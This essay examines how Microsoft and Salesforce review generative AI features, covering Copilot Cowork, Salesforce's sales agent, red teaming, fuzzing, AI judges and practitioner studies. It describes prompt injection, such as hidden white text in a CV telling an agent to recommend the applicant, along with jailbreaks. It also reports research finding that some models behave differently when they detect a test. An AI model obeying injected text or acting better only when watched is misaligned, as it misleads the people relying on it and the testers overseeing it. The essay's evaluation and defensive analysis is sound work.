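Microsoft now automates much of the work of deciding which requirements a generative AI feature must meet. An employee who wants to release a feature answers a few factual questions, and software selects the requirements based on the answers. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand their product's initial risks. It has also added quality checks to make sure the software chooses suitable requirements.

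Some cases go to a separate Sensitive Use review, run by the company's Office of Responsible AI. A case qualifies if a foreseeable use or misuse meets at least one of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system for safety alerts in a factory.
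- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that might discourage people from assembling.

The word "misuse" makes these criteria broader than the EU AI Act's high-risk class. Excluding hiring decisions from its intended uses might keep an interview-summary tool out of that class, but the tool would still need a Sensitive Use review because recruiters would foreseeably use the summaries to choose candidates anyway. Read literally, the criteria would cover almost any general writing assistant. Microsoft presumably reads them more narrowly, since otherwise it would have far more Sensitive Use cases.

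From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, accounted for about 30% of the generative AI reviews and more than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases. The Sensitive Use programme has received over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so roughly a quarter of them arrived in those 12 months.

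Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases, or about 135, were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, nearly 21% (around 28) were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% (around 14) were for financial services. Custom systems are much easier to review than a product like Copilot, because reviewers know who the customer is and what it wants to do instead of having to consider thousands of customers at once.

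Assuming about 250 working days in a year, Microsoft handled ten generative AI reviews and nearly two Sensitive Use cases a day. If each generative AI review took one person a full day, it would need ten full-time reviewers. If each took a week, it would need 50. Microsoft doesn't give the hours or the number of reviewers in its account of the process, but no committee could debate ten features a day with much care, so most features probably get a standard set of requirements and a fairly quick check.

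The initial questions matter a great deal because a feature wrongly assigned to light review may never reach a specialist who could correct its risk score. If 2% of cases were misdirected this way, that would be 50 features a year. Microsoft could estimate the true rate by fully reviewing a random sample of lightly reviewed features, and its quality checks may already do something similar.

Microsoft doesn't say how many features its reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, so its totals measure only workload. A low rejection rate wouldn't prove that the reviews were weak, because teams may drop a doubtful idea before submitting it or fix it during the review. The number of features changed because of a review would be more informative than the rejection rate.

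### Copilot Cowork goes through review

Microsoft says Copilot Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Cowork is an agent within Microsoft 365 that can send emails, schedule meetings, create documents and post in Teams. A user might ask it to research a topic, write a report and send it to colleagues.

The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They identified harmful content and inaccurate or unreliable results as key risks. They were also concerned about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and about cross-prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an applicant could put white text on a white background in a CV, telling the agent to recommend them for an interview.

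The product team then built its own tests for these risks. Microsoft reports that they showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures or basis for comparison. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork adds that some tests checked whether the agent could be manipulated into emailing the wrong people, acting without approval or exceeding the user's permissions.

As its main safeguard, Cowork shows the user a preview to approve or cancel before it sends an email or schedules a meeting. It also labels medium- and high-risk actions as such. Users can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action, but the choice lasts only until the conversation ends.

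According to the card, approval guarantees that Cowork takes no irreversible action without explicit human consent. But elsewhere Microsoft mentions an exception for users who already gave permission in their initial instructions. The two statements are consistent only if permission given in advance counts as explicit consent. A user who types "summarise the complaints and email them to the whole team" might have approved the email before seeing what it says about a colleague.

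Like other approval steps, this one does little to prevent deliberate misuse. A manager who asks Cowork to invite only staff under 40 to a training course will also approve the invitations.

Another guardrail makes Cowork refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics. This part of the review bears most directly on how customers treat other people, but it has the least published evidence. Microsoft doesn't name either practice among the key risks it found. The card lists safety tests for hate, violence, jailbreaks and several other subjects, but none for whether Cowork refuses to rate an employee. One listed test, "ungrounded attributes", may come close, since it presumably covers claims about people that the source material doesn't support.

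A test of this refusal would have to include indirect requests. Cowork lets users schedule prompts and write up to 50 custom skills, which are sets of instructions for recurring work. Microsoft doesn't validate these skills. A manager could write one that lists each team member's late tasks and unanswered emails, and run it every Friday. After a few months, the lists would effectively rank the team, even though the manager had never asked for an evaluation.

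Microsoft released Cowork in stages, first in late March 2026 through Frontier, its early-access programme, and then to customers generally in June. In between, the team collected feedback and checked whether the safeguards worked in real use. This is a good way to find faults that annoy people, such as emails sent to the wrong recipient, but it is less suited to finding misuse, because satisfied users don't report it.

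### Salesforce's Trusted AI Review

Product managers in Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use conduct its reviews. A product team answers the intake questions, and the office scores the answers to decide which products need a closer look. For those products, a reviewer holds a first meeting with the team and opens a shared Slack channel. Together they go through the product's uses, technology and audience, and assess each risk with and without safeguards. A separate testing group checks the safeguards where necessary.

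Unusually, Salesforce files ethical problems as "bugs" in the same system that its engineers use for software faults. Each bug gets an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and a serious one can delay or block a launch. A busy team can agree with an ethical recommendation and then do nothing about it, but a bug with a deadline is harder to forget. Somebody still has to decide how severe each bug is, and Salesforce doesn't report how many launches such bugs have blocked.

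Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* counts over 600 trusted AI reviews of the company's "AI products and features" in its 2026 financial year. Salesforce's summary for the same year lists more than 370 reviews of internal uses of AI and more than 240 of AI capabilities for customers. These add up to just over 610, so the two documents probably describe the same reviews. If so, only about 40% of the reviews covered AI that customers could misuse, which is roughly one per working day.

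One of the two cases Salesforce published in February 2025 covers its AI sales agent, which emails potential customers, answers common questions and books calls. The reviewers considered what would happen if a recipient swore at the agent, and the team had it stay polite and remove that person from the mailing list. The reviewers also considered culturally sensitive questions, such as ones about religious clothing. The agent searches the company's own material for an answer and passes the question to a human if its confidence is low. Other safeguards deal with leaks of customer data and attempts to manipulate the agent. The agent must also identify itself as an AI.

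The review found that managers had no good way to oversee all the agent's emails together, a weakness the team hadn't fixed. Salesforce deserves credit for publishing this. However, almost all the risks listed in the review come from the agent itself or from the people who receive its emails. The published case doesn't discuss a customer that uses the agent to contact only people in wealthy postcodes, or to give older people a worse offer. Such a customer would have no reason to attack the agent, which would be working as configured.

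The other case is a feature for universities that summarises a student's record before a meeting with an adviser. It draws on earlier conversations, questionnaires and alerts. The reviewers worried that it would repeat or amplify prejudice in advisers' notes. For example, if one adviser had called a student "difficult" after an argument about a lost form, the next might read that word at the top of a summary with no mention of the argument.

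Salesforce's team instructed the model to rely on factual data and avoid assumptions based on demographics, and also tested for bias. The reviewers suggested that the company's ethical testing team run further tests, then approved the feature with the safeguards they had recommended. The instruction probably helps prevent invented stereotypes, but it is less clear what the model should do with the word "difficult", because the adviser did in fact write it.

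As a safeguard, advisers can review and edit each summary before saving it, but the feature exists because they have hundreds of students and little time to prepare between appointments. An adviser with no time to read the record is unlikely to check a summary of 250 to 300 words against it. Links from each statement to the original note would make checking quicker, but they would help only advisers who suspected a mistake.

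### Trust patterns and ethical debt

Reviewers who see hundreds of features meet the same problems repeatedly. Salesforce has therefore turned some of its solutions into "trust patterns", which it defines as reusable design approaches for common AI risks. They include telling people that AI wrote a text, showing the sources of an answer, planning what the software does when it can't complete a task, and adding a deliberate pause before a risky choice, called mindful friction.

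A pattern saves each team from designing its own solution, and customers learn to recognise it. It also makes review faster, because the reviewer can check whether the team used the pattern correctly instead of judging a new design. But a flaw in a pattern affects every product that uses it. If users click past a notice in one product, they will probably click past it in the others. Patterns also suit risks that many features share, so a reviewer who relies on them too much may miss misuse specific to one feature, such as searching interview summaries for mentions of pregnancy.

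Sometimes a team can't build every safeguard before launch. In a 2023 interview with LRN, Salesforce vice president Rob Katz called the safeguards left unbuilt "ethical debt", after technical debt, the shortcuts programmers take to finish sooner and have to fix later. His reviewers separate recommendations a product must have from those that would be nice to have. The nice-to-have ones go on the product's list of future work, where they compete with everything else the team wants to build. Katz gives the example of releasing a basic version of a feature that explains the AI's answers and logging the need for a better one.

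Recording postponed safeguards as ethical debt is useful because teams usually forget the ones they don't record. Ethical debt differs from technical debt in who is affected, though. Programmers who take a shortcut have to deal with it themselves when they next change the code, which gives them a reason to fix it. If a vendor postpones a safeguard against biased summaries, students are the ones harmed, and the product team may never hear from those students.

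A reviewer can reasonably let a team release a good explanation now and a better one later. It is much less reasonable to let a team release an agent that emails thousands of people before managers have a practical way to oversee it, as Salesforce appears to have done. A vendor could limit the damage by setting a deadline for each postponed safeguard and switching the feature off for new customers if the team misses it. Salesforce's deadlines for ethical bugs are a partial version of this.

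### Testing for misuse

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful or forbidden results. At Microsoft, the independent AI Red Team tests high-risk products, and product teams usually test the rest themselves. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, or about one for every 25 generative AI reviews, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same period and one operation may cover several features. Product teams must do most of the red teaming, then, using tools and guidance from the specialists.

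People can invent new attacks but are slow at repeating them, so Salesforce uses "fuzzing", in which software generates random variations of attacks that have already worked and records which variations succeed. For larger tests, Microsoft uses one AI model to play a hostile user and another to judge the tested system's replies. Human experts write the judging model's instructions and revise them when its ratings differ too much from those of human assessors.

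An AI judge can assess thousands of conversations, but it may make the same mistake in many of them. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant gaps in the validity of AI judges and common red-teaming measures. They also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test. These models were more likely to comply with a harmful request if it seemed hypothetical, so an artificial test could make a model look less safe than it is in real use. A model that behaved better when it recognised a test would look safer than it is, which is a more dangerous error.

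Salesforce's best-known test of this kind covered the limits that customers set on an agent's topics in Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Katz told ITP Techblog in 2024 that the company had tested these limits with 8,000 adversarial prompts. Salesforce made the prompts from synthetic customer records and varied them with programs called "mutators".

Some variations tested for discrimination. In a pilot with the restaurant booking company OpenTable, Salesforce wanted to make sure that "Peter" and "Pedro" would get the same kind of response when asking for a table at a five-star restaurant. Other tests compared postcodes in rich and poor areas, or customers paying with a debit card and with a Platinum American Express card. If only one detail changes and the answers differ consistently, that detail is very likely the cause.

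Katz said that the topic limits held up "very well", but gave no pass rate. He was also judging only whether the agent stayed on topic. An agent that kept to restaurant bookings could still serve Pedro less well than Peter, for example by offering him a worse table.

Even if the agent had passed all 8,000 prompts, a standard approximation puts the upper limit on its true failure rate for prompts of that kind at 3 in 8,000, or about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail 375 times in a million such prompts. The estimate also doesn't cover the prompts real users write that no mutator produces.

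Unequal treatment is even harder to detect, because a single answer rarely proves it. If the agent finds a table for Peter 90% of the time and for Pedro 87%, a tester would need about 1,800 independent requests under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. A tester who tried each name 20 times would most likely conclude that the agent was fair. Testing several names, postcodes and payment cards across many topics quickly uses up 8,000 prompts.

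Salesforce also asked employees with varied backgrounds to hold longer conversations with the agent. This makes sense because bias may appear only after several exchanges, for instance if the agent's replies take on an impatient tone with someone whose English is imperfect. The employees probably won't produce enough conversations for statistical analysis, but they can notice condescension that a program comparing bookings wouldn't detect.

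All these tests examine how a feature treats people when the customer has asked for nothing improper. A vendor can also test how the feature responds to improper requests. For the interview summaries, a tester could pose as a recruiter and ask for candidates who would "fit in with a young team", then repeat the request in 50 wordings, some of them polite. Few published tests take this form, even though a vendor could take the prompts from its own list of foreseeable misuses.

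### A fall from 69% to 4%

Salesforce's most impressive published result is a fall in biased outputs from 69% to 4%, achieved before launch with a systems integrator, a firm that adapts software for customers. Salesforce doesn't name the firm or the product. It also doesn't say what counted as biased, who judged the outputs, how many there were, or what changed between the two measurements.

The meaning of the figures depends mostly on the testers' prompts. A product that gave biased answers to 69% of ordinary requests would be close to unsellable, so the testers were probably trying to provoke bias. In that case, the rate in normal use may be far below 4%. If the requests were ordinary, a 4% rate means that a customer that sent 10,000 generated emails would send about 400 biased ones.

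The improvement may also be smaller than it looks if the team used the same prompts to fix and retest the product, because the fixes could work for those prompts and little else. Salesforce warns of a similar problem with public benchmarks, on which a model may score well because the questions were in its training data. The figures also don't measure whether the outputs remained useful. A feature that refused every request would produce no biased outputs.

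Salesforce also reports a 35% reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from an AI marketing feature, but doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 13% or from 2% to 1.3%. A vendor could clear up most of these doubts with a single page giving the number of prompts, a few examples, the definition of bias and the result on prompts the product team had never seen.

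## What studies of practitioners show about review

Microsoft and Salesforce publish their own accounts of their reviews. Researchers have also interviewed, surveyed and tested people who build and review AI products, usually without naming their employers. A review can stop recruiters from using a writing assistant to rank applicants only if someone on the product team thinks of that misuse and has a reason to report it when a launch is near, and the reviewer can get the product changed. The studies are fairly encouraging about whether teams can think of misuse, but much less encouraging about whether they report it and act on it.

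### Thinking of the misuse

People who build AI features often don't think about harm unless something leads them to. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked ten Google employees how they wrote prompts for new AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms at that stage, but none of the other six did.

Farsight is a tool meant to change this. It reads the prompt a developer is writing and shows news reports of related incidents. It then uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it would affect and how it could hurt them. For comparison, Wang and colleagues compiled a written guide from existing material, including Microsoft's instructions for anticipating harm.

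In a test of Farsight, 42 Google employees each spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms an email summariser might cause. Each then used either Farsight, a reduced version of Farsight, or a guide on a different feature, and afterwards listed harms unaided again for an article summariser. Participants who used either version of Farsight listed significantly more harms than on their first attempt. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the comparison was with each group's own earlier lists.

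Raters judged the average harm to be about as likely and as severe as before, which suggests that participants weren't just adding unlikely or minor harms to their lists. But this evidence is weak, because the three people who rated each harm agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Company reviewers know more about a product than these raters did, but if people experienced in responsible AI barely agree on how serious a harm is, the scores that companies use to sort features may depend a good deal on who assigns them.

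*PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to privacy and also asked participants what they would do about the risks they found. The 24 participants built AI products but weren't privacy experts. Each assessed either a meeting summariser or a social media feature that picks the audience for a post from a short description, such as friends in music groups but no relatives. Half received suggestions from a language model, and half filled in a template with the same steps. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each participant had used.

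The experts rated the relevance of the risks at an average of 5.09 on a six-point scale when participants had the language model and 4.06 when they had the template. Their average ratings for whether the plans dealt with those risks were 4.37 and 3.35. Both groups were better at finding risks than at fixing them. Participants were also more confident in their plans than the experts were, expecting them to work against 78% of the risks.

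These scores are for finished reports that could include the language model's suggestions, so they don't show that anyone became better at foreseeing risks. The study also had no group that worked without either version. Still, with only the template, one participant predicted that managers would use the meeting summariser to judge how engaged people were, which is close to what Microsoft now blocks in Teams. In an earlier trial, another participant admitted they didn't like to assume "our user doing something pretty bad". A form with an explicit question about misuses at least makes it normal to mention them.

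### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team between 2021 and October 2024. It recommends starting with a harm that could happen in the real world and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The possible harms depend on where a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. The same model could help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in a patient's summary could do far more damage.

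Microsoft's testers also point out that most safety research assumes a hostile user. They play ordinary users too, because a system that produces harmful content for someone who meant no harm is probably worse than one that does so only when tricked. In one test, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

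However, the ordinary user in these tests gets harmful content by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues define safety harms mainly as illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech. A manager who asks for a ranking of the team and gets a polite one has received no such content. Testers could follow all the advice and still miss this misuse unless it was on their initial list of harms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as bias are hard to measure, because one bad answer doesn't show how often similar prompts would produce another, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They also expect the work never to be complete, so they aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. That makes sense against criminals, but it helps less against a recruiter who can misuse a feature by typing one sentence.

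### Letting AI do some of the testing

AI can also help people test more. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students try to make a shopping chatbot fail. The students worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although 35 students had no success either way. The students decided what counted as success, and with the agents they could see an AI's verdict first, so part of the increase may come from students judging success differently.

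The students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without edits. One said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But they didn't accept every failure the agent flagged. It flagged one in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students counted only 51 as successful attacks.

A professional reviewer has more at stake than a student in a class exercise, but may have just as little time. A vendor that adopts review agents could ask reviewers to record their own verdict before seeing the agent's.

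### Having a reason to report it

Product managers coordinate the people who build a product and usually have to get it released on time. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States, most of them in the technology industry. They also surveyed 303 people in product management and related roles, just over half of them in the United States. About 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one of eight practices for using generative AI responsibly:

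| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar transparency work | 30.7% |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% |
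| None of these | 19.8% |

The 80% includes people who only took a course. Red teaming and bias testing, which are among the activities most likely to uncover misuse, are in the lower half of the table. The list doesn't include asking how customers might misuse a product.

The low figures may overstate neglect at software vendors, because only about a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology. The survey was also open to people who only used generative AI at work and had no product to red-team, such as a marketing manager at a factory who drafts text with a chatbot. But the figures may also understate neglect, because respondents were describing their own conduct, and people tend to do that generously.

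The most common obstacle was uncertainty about what responsibility looked like, which about 77% of respondents reported. In the same list of challenges, 27% ticked "none", so some must have ticked both. One interviewee, whom the study calls Jae, said that many people "don't even know how to conceptualize risk". Another, Peter, said so many teams and so much bureaucracy were involved before a release that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool as responsible.

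Jae also said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". Under such a system, a product manager who warns that recruiters could use a new feature to rank applicants may delay the launch and miss a promotion. If the warning prevents the misuse, nobody will see the harm it avoided, so the company has little reason to reward the manager.

Smith and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to adopt each practice if their leaders were committed to responsible AI or their employer had a policy on generative AI. The association was strongest for red teaming, where respondents whose employer had a policy had about 14 times the odds of doing it. The study's summary describes this as "fourteen times more likely", which is too strong. If 2% of people without a policy did red teaming, 14 times the odds would mean that about 22% of people with one did, or roughly 11 times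 the share. The policy may also not be the cause, since a company that writes one has probably also hired people to do the testing.

Clear incentives were associated with bias testing, audits and red teaming, but not significantly with protecting privacy or documenting models. This makes sense, because the last two are easier, and a manager can do them alone without delaying anything. Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company sent out the interview invitation on the understanding that it wouldn't see the data.

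### Engineers who leave misuse to the customer

Engineers may have even less reason to raise a customer's misuse if they never meet customers. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought someone else should deal with them. A developer of translation demonstrations believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another had no time in the working week for responsible AI because nobody had asked for it.

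Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, which means building software from self-contained parts so that programmers can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. The engineers divided responsibility for the consequences of their work in the same way. One user experience researcher said that software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments at his company. He talked to customers and might have known more about how they would use the product, but completing the assessments wasn't his role. A review that starts with such an assessment may therefore rely on someone who knows less about customers than a colleague does.

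Vendors of finished features are closer to the customer than many of these engineers, and participants felt more in control the closer they were to a specific use. The technical lead at a company selling virtual reality software said the company vetted its customers and its staff had met most of them in person. He added that this "doesn't scale". A vendor with thousands of customers is already too large to vet them this way.

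Vendors can also have commercial reasons to be cautious. One participant's employer had cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using the employer's software unethically. This incentive is weaker for a meeting or recruitment feature, because the press seldom reports misuse inside a customer's office.

In one case from the study, a client wanted what it called "object tracking". The engineer who checked the client's videos saw garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. She worried that the software would report workers on a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client left. No ethics form stopped the project, and she might never have objected if she hadn't watched the videos.

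Two later papers, *No One to Blame* (2026) and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), repeat the point that responsibility gets lost between teams or companies. Both cite Widder and Nafus for it, so they add little independent support. Peter's account of trusting his colleagues is better confirmation because it comes from new interviews with people in a different job.

### Being able to change the product

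A reviewer who hears about a misuse may still be unable to act on it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff lacked the authority to require changes and had to persuade people to make them. One rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

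Product teams often came to ethics teams only after training a model, when any change threatened the launch date. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw such concrete evidence. He also had three bosses in three months, and such reorganisations break up the personal relationships that persuasion depends on. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team against "somebody's product launch".

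The interviews also included a director outside the ethics team who had never consulted his company's fairness specialists. He said problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This is less damning than it sounds, because one such recommendation would be enough to put an auditor in that group, and an auditor whose suggestions are all accepted may be asking for too little.

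The newer interviews partly correct this account. Ali and colleagues describe ethics staff spending much of their effort on winning over product managers, because product managers made the product decisions. The product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set higher up in the company, and left ethical decisions to more senior managers. Both groups have some motive to say that others hold the power, and both could be partly right. A product manager can leave a safeguard out of the schedule, but probably can't delay a launch alone.

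The correction suggests that ethics staff should seek a senior executive's support before a dispute arises, instead of negotiating with each product manager in turn, but it doesn't give them any more power. Formal powers, such as Salesforce's rule that a serious ethical bug can block a launch, may work even better. Ali and colleagues' interviews can't show whether such powers work, because the fieldwork took place around 2022, before many companies had reviews for generative AI, and the employers aren't named. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of the literature, also lists a lack of power to act among four common barriers.

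Even a well-supported testing team may not control what happens to its findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. This is reasonable because the product teams know the software best, but they also have launch dates to meet.

Park and colleagues showed the students' results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce, to find out what reviewers would need to act. The practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested as well as what had failed, and to repeat a successful attack after a fix. Repeating an attack would particularly help a reviewer with little authority, because a product team can hardly call a problem solved if the same prompt still causes it. The practitioners also wanted to check the AI agents themselves, for example to see whether their attacks were out of date.

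The four people disagreed about what to fix first. One put severity ahead of frequency, another started with the most common type of failure, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems even if they were rare. Four people are too few to show how common any of these views is, but their disagreement fits the low agreement among raters in the Farsight study.

### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

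Interviews are a good way to learn how people experience review, such as why the wrong employee fills in a form or why a warning goes unreported. Neither interviews nor the tests of tools can show how much misuse a review prevents, because none of these studies compared customers' behaviour after release with and without a review. A team might list 20 harms and release the feature unchanged, while a frustrated ethics specialist might have talked colleagues out of several bad ideas. To measure prevention, a vendor could randomly choose which features get a fuller review and later compare how often customers misuse the features in each group.

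The interviewees may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may be unusually dissatisfied, but the people with the worst experiences may have been unable to take part. Smith and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals, which may have favoured people already interested in responsible AI.

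Companies can plausibly reply that they have better evidence but can't publish it. Records of misuse that a review prevented would describe unreleased products and sometimes a customer's confidential plans, and a detailed account of a weakness could help people exploit it. Bias tests also carry a legal risk because rejected applicants could use the results in court, as the plaintiffs suing Workday hoped to do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason suppliers don't tell the organisations that use their AI what they know about risks.

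The reply explains why outsiders haven't seen the evidence, but gives them no reason to think it is favourable. Confidentiality also doesn't rule out all publication. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe real tests, including one that got a model to help with illegal activities, without naming the products. A vendor could also publish figures by letting an outside researcher inspect its review records under a confidentiality agreement and release only the totals. Guidehouse's reports on Meta's advertising system, which were required by a settlement, come close to this.
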